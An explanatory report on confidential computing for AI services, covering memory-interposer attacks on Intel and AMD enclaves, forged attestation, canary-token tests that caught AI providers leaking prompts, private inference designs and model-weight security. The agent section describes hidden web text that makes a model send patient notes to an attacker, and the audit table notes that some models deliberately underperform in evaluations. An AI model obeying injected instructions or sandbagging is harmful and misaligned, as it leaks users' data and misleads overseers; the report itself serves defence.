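DDR5 seemed to offer some protection against active devices because its redesigned wiring made the redirection used in Battering RAM impractical. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an active device could attack DDR5 in another way. A small circuit board blocks chosen writes, so the memory keeps its old contents. Because these still decrypt correctly, the processor cannot detect that the update failed. The counters in the original SGX would have detected the old data.

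De Meulemeester and colleagues used dropped writes on TDX to put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode and to forge attestation reports. They could also interfere with protected machines on AMD. Their interposer runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky laboratory equipment and a slower memory bus, which an operator might notice. Like them, it requires control of the server's software, and it costs under $200 to build, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

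| | Memory | Cost | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Records traffic | Attestation key from SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Redirects traffic | Data from SGX; forged attestation on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Records traffic | Keys from TDX and SEV-SNP, including attestation keys |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Drops writes | Debug mode and forged attestation on TDX; interference with SEV-SNP |

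### From a processor's key to the GPU

None of these devices touches a GPU, but they can still defeat NVIDIA's protection because a confidential GPU relies on the confidential virtual machine beside it. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could use attestation keys obtained through TEE.fail against NVIDIA's confidential computing. AI workloads can then pass attestation while running outside any TEE.

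Suppose someone has extracted the attestation key from one Intel processor, and the hospital wants to use a model on a TDX server with an H100.

1. The attacker runs the AI company's software in an ordinary virtual machine, whose memory they can read.
2. The hospital's client sends its nonce and asks for a report.
3. The attacker writes a report containing the nonce, the expected measurements and the hash of their own certificate, and signs it with the stolen key.
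4. The client finds that every signature leads back to Intel's root certificate and that the other conditions hold.
5. The client sends the patient records, and the attacker reads them in the virtual machine's memory.

The GPU may be genuine, with a report showing that it runs NVIDIA's firmware in confidential mode, and it will encrypt everything it sends to the driver. But the driver is now in the attacker's virtual machine. In designs like WhatsApp's, where the measured code inside the virtual machine checks the GPU, the attacker can skip that check. A key-release service that trusts the forged report would also give the attacker the key to the AI company's model weights.

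### Why one stolen key matters to everyone

A key stolen from one machine can expose the hospital's data even if nobody has tampered with the server that holds them, because many verifiers accept a report from any genuine chip with current firmware.

Let *p* be the chance that someone extracts the key from any one machine, and *n* the number of machines the verifier accepts. If the extractions are independent, the chance that at least one key has been stolen is

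*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at 1 in 100,000 and 100,000 accepted machines, the chance that every key is still safe is 0.99999 to the power of 100,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one theft is about 63%. The value of *p* is only an illustration, but the other rows show how strongly the result depends on the number of machines.

| Machines accepted | Chance of at least one stolen key |
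|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.99% |

This calculation understates the verifier's risk because it treats theft as an accident that might happen to any server. An attacker can buy a server with a suitable processor and extract its key at home, with as much time and equipment as they like. A verifier that accepts every chip Intel has made will accept the attacker's chip.

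The attacker then has to get the victim's data onto the compromised machine. A cloud provider can do this by starting the customer's workload there. An outsider can try the diversion attacks on attested TLS described in the previous section.

A firmware update can give a processor a new attestation key, but it does not solve the problem because the memory encryption stays the same. TEE.fail extracted keys from fully updated machines. The manufacturer can revoke a stolen key's certificate only once it knows about the theft, which is hard to notice if the thief leaves the original machine working normally.

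The most useful defence is the optional eighth condition, a list of known machines. A client that accepts only 100 servers in a guarded building will reject an attacker's home server even if its signature is valid. The list does not help if the attacker can gain access to one of those servers. It also has to be drawn up by someone trustworthy, who will often be the cloud provider.

### Whether these are flaws at all

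The chip makers treat software attacks very differently from attacks with an interposer. AMD issued fixes for Fabricked, BreakFAST and StackWarp. It gave no severity score to TEE.fail, which it considers out of scope, and planned no fix. Intel likewise stressed that WireTap and Battering RAM both assume an adversary with direct access to the hardware.

The makers have practical reasons for this position. Data centres have guards and locks, and protecting all of a large server's memory against replay would slow the server down. But AMD's 2020 argument that such attacks take considerable resources is weakened by a device that costs less than 50 euros. The main obstacle for an attacker is still physical access, and the cloud provider, which customers buy the technology to guard against, has the easiest access.

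Researchers and ANSSI object more to how companies sell confidential computing than to its engineering. ANSSI says commercial providers often present it as giving a remote workload the same confidentiality and integrity as one on the customer's premises, which would include resistance to physical attack. Jo Van Bulck of KU Leuven said that even the most advanced products remain vulnerable to someone with limited physical access to a server's motherboard.

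The severity scores for software attacks are open to criticism too. AMD rated StackWarp 3.2 out of 10, or "low", on one version of the industry's standard scale and 4.6, or "medium", on a newer one. It rated Fabricked 5.9. AMD recorded no loss of confidentiality for either attack, yet Zhang and colleagues used StackWarp to recover a private key, and Schlüter and colleagues could decrypt all of a victim's memory after using Fabricked. AMD could reply that it scored the fault itself, which corrupts data, and not everything an attacker might do with it. But for an earlier flaw that let an administrator load malicious microcode, the lowest-level instructions in the processor, AMD gave a score of 7.2 and counted a high loss of both confidentiality and integrity.

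The standard scale also lowers a score when an attack requires administrator rights. This makes sense on an ordinary server, where an administrator can read everything anyway. But a TEE is meant to keep the administrator out, so the scale lowers the score for attacks by the person the customer is worried about. The hospital's security team would be wrong to put off the StackWarp fix because of its "low" rating. In its notice on BreakFAST, AMD encourages customers to work out scores for their own systems.

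How quickly a fix reaches servers matters as well as how severe the flaw is. AMD told SecurityWeek that fixes for StackWarp had been available since July 2025, six months before the announcement. But AMD delivers many of its fixes to server makers, who must build them into their own updates, and the server's operator must then install them. A customer depends on AMD, the server maker and the operator, and can verify that a fix is installed only if it shows up in the attestation report.

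### ANSSI's case for using it anyway

ANSSI concluded that confidential computing cannot withstand targeted attacks by a hostile administrator. TEE.fail and the 2026 attacks on AMD's internal network came later and support that conclusion. ANSSI also notes that no confidential computing product is certified under Common Criteria, the main international scheme for independent security evaluation. The scheme does not yet have a set of requirements for this kind of product.

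The agency still recommends turning on confidential virtual machines wherever they are available, as one of several layers of defence. It considers this a net benefit in most cases, even for customers who never set up attestation. The protection makes spying by other tenants harder and stops an administrator, or malware with an administrator's rights, from directly reading a customer's memory. An attacker who could once copy patient records with a single command now needs either a server left unpatched against a flaw like StackWarp or a device attached to the memory wiring.

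How much confidential computing helps depends on whom the hospital fears. If it trusts its cloud provider but worries about a curious employee or a break-in, the extra layer blocks the easiest attacks and gives the provider time to install fixes for the harder ones. If it fears the provider itself, ANSSI's advice applies, which is to change provider or use hardware the hospital owns and guards. Confidential computing can still add a barrier there.

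ANSSI also wants customers to plan for the next break. Besides checking firmware versions, they should decide beforehand how they would detect tampering with a workload. ANSSI wants providers to be ready to install firmware fixes as soon as the chip makers release them.

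## AI services that promise not to see the user's data

Most AI services protect prompts with a contract. Some offer terms known as zero data retention, under which the company does not routinely store a prompt or its answer after processing the request. A hospital that sends patient records to such a service could sue if the company broke those terms, but it would probably never find out, because it cannot inspect the servers that process the records.

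### Testing the promise with planted secrets

The industrial security company Dragos found a way to detect some broken promises from outside. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports the results. From July to November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web link and a set of credentials, such as a key to an empty AWS account. If anyone later opened the link or tried the credentials, Dragos knew which prompt they had read. Security engineers call these planted secrets canary tokens.

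Intruders broke into three inference providers, companies that run models on behalf of others, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) dates the earliest breach to mid-July. In the largest breach, the intruder stole every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. These included requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the intruder was copying traffic as it arrived. Some of the stolen requests carried a zero-retention flag, which tells the provider not to keep data but doesn't stop an intruder from copying it. Real customers' requests passed through the same systems, and Dragos believes the intruders almost certainly copied those too (Constantin, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*,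 2026).

Other leaks happened without a break-in. On one marketplace for cheap inference, sellers logged the prompts they received, and at least one tried out the passwords in them. A routing service had been sending some of its customers' traffic to that marketplace without telling them. A Chinese AI lab, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked for zero retention or no data collection.

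According to the Chinese-language news summary *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, including zero-retention ones, saved the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax said it had switched this off on the affected routes and deleted the links. Apart from the opened links, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

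An opened link shows that something besides the model processed the prompt, but not that anyone kept the whole text. Dragos had better evidence of storage in one case, when someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so that person must have been reading a stored copy. The method cannot prove that a provider doesn't store prompts, because a company that stores them but never uses the secrets in them leaves no trace.

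OpenRouter, a gateway that passes customers' requests to many inference providers, responded on 22 November in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It had removed three providers and withdrawn zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's service for one model. Some of these removals were precautions, so 125 is not a count of proven violations. OpenRouter is adapting the canary tests to run continuously, and wants assurances and validation before it restores an endpoint's status. This should deter careless providers, but customers would still rely on spot checks.

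### When the provider did use a TEE

A TEE should let the customer check the promise in advance. If the hospital encrypts its records so that only attested code can decrypt them, an intruder who copies traffic as it enters the provider's network gets only ciphertext, and so does any reseller along the way. Even so, two companies that sell this kind of inference reported break-ins in November 2026.

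One was Phala, which runs only TEE-based inference. Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that Phala was apparently among the three providers OpenRouter removed. The breached server was in a bypass mode meant for developers, and the attack also relied on a breach of Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the TEE. An open-source developer had previously reported production traffic passing through software left in that mode. Miller, who reviews such systems, thinks a properly used TEE would have stopped the theft. The evidence that the intruder was copying incoming traffic fits this view, if the copying happened in Phala's breach.

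The other company, NEAR AI, had a flaw inside the TEE. Its servers ran SGLang, the open-source serving program from the speed tests. One of SGLang's administrative routes can run incoming data as code. NEAR AI had set no password on these routes, and a bug in its proxy let an outsider reach them. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) states that on 8 November the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. Attestation does not detect such a flaw, because it checks only that the expected program is running, and the flaw is part of that program.

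NEAR AI publishes its code, and a company called teemoon, which makes an app for the service, had noted in August that the routes had no password. But teemoon missed the route that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software stack under both companies' services, a 2025 review of a component called dstack.

Resellers can also undo the protection. Venice passes encrypted prompts to TEEs that other companies run. In the format it uses, the key for encrypting the answer is sent outside the encrypted part of the request, and Venice's server rewrites it every time. An insider at Venice could substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed this.

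### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced the best-known system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It originally ran only on servers Apple designed around its own chips.

Apple's original design removes the tools an operator could use to look inside a server, rather than hiding a virtual machine from its host. The servers have no remote command line or general-purpose logging, and staff get only the measurements that Apple specified in advance. Apple calls this "no privileged runtime access" and intends it to hold even when engineers are dealing with an outage.

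A request takes these steps:

1. The phone obtains single-use credentials that prove it belongs to a legitimate user without showing which one.
2. Apple's load balancer, which does not know who the user is, proposes a group of servers, and the phone receives their attestations.
3. The phone compares each server's software measurement with a public, append-only log of releases. It refuses to use any server whose software is not listed.
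4. The phone encrypts the request to the remaining servers' keys and sends it through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's network address from Apple.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. It also discards its storage keys at every restart, so anything left on the disk becomes unreadable.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 support what Apple calls non-targetability. Suppose a spy has taken over one server and wants a particular minister's requests. The spy cannot direct them to that server, because they contain nothing that the load balancer could use to identify the minister. The server receives only a random share of everyone's traffic, so the spy would have to compromise a large part of the system to be fairly sure of intercepting the minister's requests.

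Step 3 makes it risky for Apple to change the software secretly. The company publishes the software image for each log entry, along with tools for running the images on a Mac, and pays researchers who find faults. It committed to publishing each image within 90 days of logging it, so a bad release could run for weeks before outsiders could study it. Most of what it publishes is compiled code, which takes longer to examine than source code.

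Under this arrangement the user trusted Apple for nearly everything. Apple made the phone, the server chip, the operating system and the root of trust, and it ran the data centers. Outsiders had narrow roles, such as operating the relay and observing some of the hardware inspections.

### The move into Google's cloud

In June 2026 Apple announced that it would run some new workloads in Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a system that keeps the original requirements but uses different hardware. The servers have Intel processors with TDX, NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, and Google's Titan security chip, which checks that a server starts with the right firmware. NVIDIA says the GPUs are from its Blackwell generation.

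| What the user relies on | Apple's data centres | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Apple | Intel |
| Chip that runs the model | Apple | NVIDIA |
| Root of trust | Apple | At least two independent vendors, for the components that could leak data |
| Host software | Apple | An open-source stack that Apple and Google built together |
| Approval of software releases | Apple | Apple |
| Custody of the servers | Apple | Google |

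Apple uses TDX to keep out the host, but it also puts the host's software, from the firmware to the operating system, back into the trusted computing base. Like everything else there, that software must be open to inspection and free of administrator access. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, explain that Google helped build the open-source host stack for this purpose. The side channels and StackWarp attack described in the previous section both need a hostile hypervisor, so a phone that can confirm which hypervisor is running has some protection against similar flaws even before anyone finds them.

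Apple takes two further measures against stolen attestation keys. It keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of every Google machine in the system. This is the list of known machines that a cautious client can check as an eighth condition. For any component that could leak user data if compromised, Apple also bases its software attestation on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors, so a key stolen from an Intel processor would not be enough to forge all the evidence.

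If the second root belongs to Google's Titan chip, as the list of hardware suggests, it is a strong defence against an outsider with a stolen Intel key, but a weaker one against Google, which makes the chip and has physical custody of the servers. An attacker using an interposer such as DDRop still needs control of the host's software, which the attested host stack makes harder to get. But the ledger does not protect against someone tampering with a machine that is already on it.

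Apple also separated components inside the server. A dedicated process handles incoming network data first, the shared inference software restarts at short intervals, and a separate confidential virtual machine holds the attested keys. An intruder who exploited a fault like NEAR AI's would still have to cross another boundary to steal the keys, but might read requests passing through the serving program in the meantime.

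Apple said in June that it would phase in the protections over a summer preview, and that an updated security guide and details of the research programme would follow later in the year. The user now has to trust at least four suppliers instead of one, in return for some checks that none of them can pass alone. Later sections discuss whether this reduces concentration.

### Google, Meta and Cohere

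Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. The table compares it with Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Apple's two systems.

| | Apple, own servers | Apple in Google Cloud | Google Private AI Compute | Meta Private Processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose hardware? | Apple | Intel, NVIDIA, Google | Google's AI chips (TPUs), with AMD processors | AMD, NVIDIA |
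| Who checks the server? | The user's device | The user's device | The user's device | The user's phone, with a log that Cloudflare keeps |
| What is public? | Software images; source code for some parts | Software images promised; open-source host stack | A technical description at launch | Measurements in the log; rebuilding the images is still difficult |
| Who has examined it? | Outside researchers, with rewards for faults | Researchers, under a programme announced in June 2026 | NCC Group, a security firm | Trail of Bits |

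NCC Group found a timing side channel in Google's relay that could, under some conditions, reveal which user had sent a request. Google considered the risk low because many users share the system. The auditors also found three faults in the attestation software, which could allow denial of service and some attacks on the protocol. Overall, they judged that Google had strongly limited the exposure of users' data unless Google as an organisation decided to expose it. This exception matters because Google designs the AI chips, runs the cloud and writes the software at both ends.

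Meta depends on outside chip makers and an outside log, so it would need more parties to cooperate in order to cheat. Its problems have been in how it put these parts together. Besides the missing nonce and the misread firmware version described earlier, Trail of Bits found two ways to feed a server unmeasured input without invalidating its attestation.

The first involved configuration files that the system loaded after taking the measurement. A malicious insider at Meta could have added a setting that made the server load an extra program at startup, and that program could have copied every message elsewhere. Meta now restricts the characters allowed in these settings and rejects dangerous settings.

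The second involved the ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. In a virtual machine the hypervisor supplies them. A hostile hypervisor could have described a fake device with the right to read and write any part of memory, and the operating system would have granted it access. Meta wrote a boot loader that checks the tables.

Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely before launch and four partly. It left eight, all low-severity or informational, and gave a reason for each. The auditors concluded that private AI on TEEs is possible but that other companies will probably repeat these mistakes, which the auditors regard as faults of implementation and not of the TEE approach. The break-ins at Phala and NEAR AI seven months later support that view. Both began in software around the model, which also supports the auditors' advice to test what happens when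 a component misbehaves.

Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses, offers Model Vault, which gives each business a separate environment that Cohere manages. This separation keeps other customers out but does not by itself keep Cohere out. A hospital considering Model Vault would therefore need to ask for the things listed in the table: an attestation its own computer can check, reference values it can trace to published code, and an audit of the whole path from its network to the model.

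### What the provider gives up

A company that cannot read requests cannot look for people who use its model to write malware or plan fraud. It also cannot examine a prompt that crashed its software or see which questions the model answers badly. Many companies therefore keep some access to requests, even when their terms sound strict.

OpenRouter's documentation distinguishes providers that train on customers' data from those that only keep it, for instance to scan for abuse or for legal reasons. A customer who forbids training but does not require zero retention may still have prompts stored for safety checks. Even under zero retention, OpenRouter screens all requests for child sexual abuse material and may keep flagged content for human review. The gateway must be able to read requests to screen them, so if customers encrypted their prompts all the way to the model, the screening would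 have to move into the TEE.

The conflict is greater for misuse that becomes apparent only across many requests. Someone might ask fifty harmless-looking questions that together amount to an attack plan. To detect the pattern, a monitor needs a record of earlier requests and a way to link them to one user. Apple's design deletes each request and conceals who sent it, so a monitor would have neither.

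Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires logs, while OpenAI has begun testing Private Safety Processing. This system looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI only a narrow safety signal, without the prompts or answers. The data stay on the customer's infrastructure, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that the customer controls.

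A narrow signal limits how much can leak. If it has 16 possible values, it carries at most four bits per request, far too little to reproduce a patient's record. But even one bit can be sensitive if the classifier, the program that decides what to flag, checks for something like whether a prompt mentions HIV. The customer therefore needs to know what the classifier looks for, but the provider has a good reason to keep that secret, since a published classifier is easier to evade. An independent auditor could inspect it under a confidentiality agreement, and attestation could then show that the server runs the version the auditor saw.

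If a customer who holds the encryption keys misuses the model, the provider cannot read the evidence without that customer's key. The provider can stop serving a customer when signals suggest misuse, but it may be unable to find out whether the alarm was false or to give investigators anything beyond those signals.

Debugging also tempts engineers to add logs, dashboards and a mode that skips the checks. The breach at Phala involved both a dashboard and a bypass mode. It is safer to reproduce faults with invented prompts on a separate test server, and to let production servers report only error codes and timings. Repairs then take longer, especially for faults that appear only with one customer's data. Security tools can create risks too, as in the MiniMax case, where the monitoring system opened the customers' links.

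### When an agent calls an outside tool

Everything so far concerns a model that reads a prompt and returns an answer. An agent can also search the web, open files or send messages, and most of the services it uses are outside the TEE.

Suppose the hospital's assistant is reviewing the record of a patient with a rare metabolic disorder and searches the web to check whether two of the patient's drugs interact. The query names the drugs, the disorder and the patient's age, which might identify the patient in a small town. The connection encrypts the query in transit, but the search company decrypts it on arrival. The company can then read these details even though the TEE has worked as designed and the attestation is valid throughout.

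The retention promise usually ends at the same boundary. OpenRouter states that its zero-retention setting governs which provider runs the model and does not apply to plugins and tools such as web search. Data sent to such tools can last for months. The Hacker News reported that one large US provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after Dragos sent it in a single request to the provider's search service.

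An attacker can also trick the agent into sending data out. A web page might contain hidden text instructing the model to open one of the attacker's web addresses with the patient's notes added to the end. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker's server logs the notes. Attestation can't prevent this because the model reads the hidden text after the measurement.

Data can also leak from an agent's memory. The intruder at NEAR AI retrieved chat history, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system that ran outside the company's TEEs. Users who had read that NEAR AI offers confidential inference might not have known that these agents lacked it.

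The strongest defence is to run the tool inside the confidential virtual machine. The hospital could keep a copy of a drug-interaction database there, so that queries never leave. Where a tool has to stay outside, the measured code can restrict the agent to a fixed list of destinations and strip names, dates and free text from what it sends. These restrictions have to be in ordinary code that the model cannot change, because a malicious web page can try to override instructions given to the model. Each of these measures makes the agent less useful, because a local database goes out of date and a fixed list rules out general web search.

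## Protecting model weights and proving facts about a model to outsiders

A TEE that hides the hospital's records from the AI company can also hide the AI company's model from the cloud provider. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, explains that weights are worth stealing because they condense the most expensive parts of a developer's work into a set of files. By published estimates, training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief could run a stolen copy for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, without the developer's safeguards or monitoring.

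Jain and colleagues argue that weights are more exposed once a model goes into service. During training, the weights change constantly and stay in a few tightly managed clusters. A finished model sits unchanged for long periods in the memory of rented GPUs, in buildings that other companies run. The Hermes attack, which they cite, reconstructs a neural network exactly from recorded traffic on an unprotected PCIe link.

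A developer may also want to hide the weights from its own staff. An engineer who can copy the files might sell them or hand them over under threat, and an intruder who takes over the engineer's account gets the same access. The experts RAND consulted agreed that insiders were a serious risk. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests easing the conflict with restricted interfaces that let staff use a model without being able to copy it.

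### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, mostly from AI companies, government and the security industry, and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacks the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts, including those of many hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | Opportunistic or moderate-effort attempts by professional hackers |
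| SL3 | Operations by cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies, which can each run more than 100 a year |
| SL5 | The few operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

Confidential computing enters at SL4 and carries over to SL5, because each level keeps the measures of those below it. RAND sets three conditions:

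1. The TEE protects against physical attacks.
2. The key that encrypts the weights originates inside the TEE and never leaves it.
3. The TEE runs only specified, audited and signed code, which outputs nothing except the model's answers.

RAND intended the TEE to be one of several defenses. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if the others fail, and SL5 requires eight. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

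### From an encrypted file to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a developer could deliver a model to a rented server without letting the cloud provider read it. The hospital's AI company would proceed as follows:

1. The company encrypts the weights and places the files in ordinary cloud storage. It can guard these files less closely than the key.
2. The company and the cloud provider agree on an inference program. It can load many different models, and both sides can inspect its source code. The company enters the program's measurement in the rules of its key-release service.
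3. The provider starts the program in a TEE, and ordinary software on the host passes in the encrypted weights.
4. The key-release service checks the program's attestation report and sends it the weights' key, encrypted so that only this TEE can read it.
5. The program decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over the encrypted channel. They stay in the GPU's protected memory while the model serves requests.

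In another version of the design, the GPU obtains the key itself and the processor only passes along ciphertext. The processor would then need no TEE, and protecting the weights would no longer depend on Intel's or AMD's memory encryption. NVIDIA's current products don't work this way, because they require a confidential virtual machine alongside the GPU.

As with the hospital's decryption key, the key-release service should be separate from the host. If the AI company uses the cloud provider's service, an attacker who takes over the company's administrator account could find the encrypted files, edit the service's rules and decrypt the weights without attacking a TEE. If the company runs the service itself, it has to build the service securely and check attestation reports correctly.

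RAND's second condition in effect requires a third arrangement, in which the key service itself runs inside a TEE. This is hard to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. In those TEEs, the service has to keep the key in the memory of a machine that must stay running, and if that machine held the only copy, a power failure would make the encrypted weights useless. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the model.

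Hiding the weights from the company's own staff takes more work, because anyone who trained the model outside a TEE has already handled them unencrypted. The company can harden the training servers and destroy the unencrypted files after step 1, or it can train the model inside a TEE from the start.

The design also suits a model that runs on a customer's premises, a setup that NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes. If the hospital ran the model on its own servers, the AI company would decide which measurements the servers had to report to receive the key. The hospital would control who could query the model, where its outputs went and what the logs contained. But the AI company would have to worry about physical attacks by the hospital, since the servers would be in the hospital's building.

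### How far present hardware meets RAND's conditions

Current hardware fails the first condition. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential GPUs did not protect against physical attacks, and the interposer attacks since then have extracted keys or forged attestation on Intel and AMD processors. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a trend towards TEEs with very low overhead, even if that means giving up physical resistance, so the market has been moving away from what RAND asked for. An H100's memory is hard to probe, but that does not help if an attacker gets the key to the weights from the processor in step 4.

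Existing products can meet the second condition, since a program in a TEE can generate a key and keep it there. A developer who uses a cloud provider's key service doesn't meet it. An attack that reads the TEE's memory or switches on debugging would expose the key wherever it was generated.

The third condition depends on attestation to keep out unapproved code. With AMD's fixes installed, a server offers reasonable protection against someone who controls only the host's software, but an attacker with physical access can still forge a report and get the key released to their own program. Auditors have to check whether the approved code outputs only answers.

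At SL4, RAND requires guards and a ban on electronic devices near the servers, which would make it harder to install an interposer. When the server is rented, however, the guards work for the cloud provider. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not provide the physical separation required at SL4, although a more tailored service might.

### Routes to theft that stay open

When it works, the design stops the host from reading the weights in memory, on the PCIe link or in storage. RAND warns that attackers have other routes to the weights that are independent of these, so stronger protection on one route does not make up for a gap in another.

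The simplest way around a TEE is to steal a copy of the weights kept outside it. Researchers may keep a copy for fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose), and engineers may keep backups. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, note that most confidential computing work concerns inference, although training systems hold equally sensitive material, including intermediate versions of the weights. Designs that put only part of a model in a TEE can leave the rest open to attack. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) reports recovering the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in about six minutes.

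An attacker can also exploit the approved program. A flaw like the one at NEAR AI, which let outsiders run code inside the TEE, could expose the weights as well as the prompts. If the key-release service still accepts the old version's measurement after the flaw is fixed, the attacker can start that version on another machine, receive the key and use the flaw to take the weights.

To slow such leaks, RAND calls for hardware at SL4 that limits the data leaving the protected installation each year to a small share of the weights' size, for example 5%. If the weights take up two terabytes, the limit is 100 gigabytes a year, and a thief using the entire allowance would need 20 years to copy them. The model's answers also count toward the limit, which at about four bytes per token allows roughly 800 tokens a second for all the installation's users together. That helps explain why the experts argued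 heatedly about this measure, with some calling it incredibly useful and others saying it would severely harm legitimate use.

Anyone who has or steals the authority to sign a new release or edit the key-release rules, or who can tamper with the computer that builds the program, can get a malicious version approved. Attestation will then correctly report that the approved program is running, so it won't reveal the attack. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk that showed some tools for building SGX enclaves were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have altered them.

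A rival can imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means sending the model a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The new model can reproduce much of the original's ability, though it is not an exact copy. RAND recommends watching for unusual patterns of queries, within each account and across all of them. A service that hides prompts from the developer makes this and other monitoring for misuse harder.

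Know-how is even harder to contain, because it is in people's heads as well as in code and documents, and can leak in a conversation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. A competitor who learns those methods can train a similar model more cheaply.

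### Testing a secret model with secret questions

An AI company may want to prove something about its model without publishing the model. Suppose a regulator wants to know how often the model produces toxic text. The company won't hand over the weights, and the auditor won't reveal the test questions, because the company could train the model on them.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running a confidential test on a confidential model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). After checking the TEE's attestation report, the company sends its encrypted model and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The TEE runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the model and the test program from interfering with the surrounding software, and outputs a single overall score. A signed attestation ties that score to hashes of the model, the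 test program and the questions, and a public log records the attestation.

The team built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves and tested a small Llama model with 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. On the toxicity benchmark, the model gave toxic answers to 12 of the 500 prompts, or 2.4%. If the regulator's limit were 3%, the signed result would support only some conclusions.

| Possible conclusion | Does the signed result support it? |
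|---|---|
| The model with this hash scored 2.4% on this test | Yes, if the TEE and its attestation key are sound |
| Its true rate on prompts of this kind is below 3% | Not firmly: if the 500 prompts are a random sample, the 95% range is about 1.4% to 4.1% |
| This was the company's first attempt | Only if the log records every attempt, including failures |
| The public is using the tested model | Only with a further attestation from the public service |
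| The model behaves the same way outside tests | No: some models deliberately underperform in evaluations |
| The model is safe | No: the test covers one kind of harm, and someone has to judge whether it is a good test |

For the fourth row, Schnabl and colleagues add a step in which the public service also runs in a TEE, which loads a model only if its hash matches the audited model's. Each answer then comes with an attestation that links it to the user's prompt, the model and the audit score. A user who receives a harmful answer could show it to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

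The hashes must refer to the same version of the model. The prototype had too little memory for the full model, so the team tested a compressed one that stores each weight in four bits. Their protocol can prove that a compressed model came from a particular full model, but not that the two behave alike. On a general-knowledge test, the compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model, although a difference in setup may explain part of the gap. A regulator should therefore ask for tests of the version the public will use.

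The prototype was also slow and expensive, because Nitro Enclaves cannot use a GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $2.61 on similar processors without the TEE and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected version therefore cost about 48 times as much as a GPU. The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, but that applies to the unprotected processors. Schnabl and colleagues expected a confidential GPU to reduce the overhead to as little as five times, and the 2026 speed tests suggest it would now be far smaller.

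An audit can give the AI company a reason to attack the TEE. In ordinary inference, the company wants the TEE to work because it protects the weights, but in an audit it might gain from a false score. If the company owns the server, it also has all the access that an interposer attack requires, so the regulator would do better to choose a machine held by someone else. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on TEEs from several makers, so that a false score would require breaking more than one. However, each extra TEE also receives the weights and the questions, and a single broken one could leak both.

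Methods for proving other facts about AI systems are at different stages of development. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) adapts attested inference for public bodies that use AI to assess funding applications. AICert, a tool for tracing how a developer trained a model, was still unfinished in August 2025, and RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* advises against using it in production.

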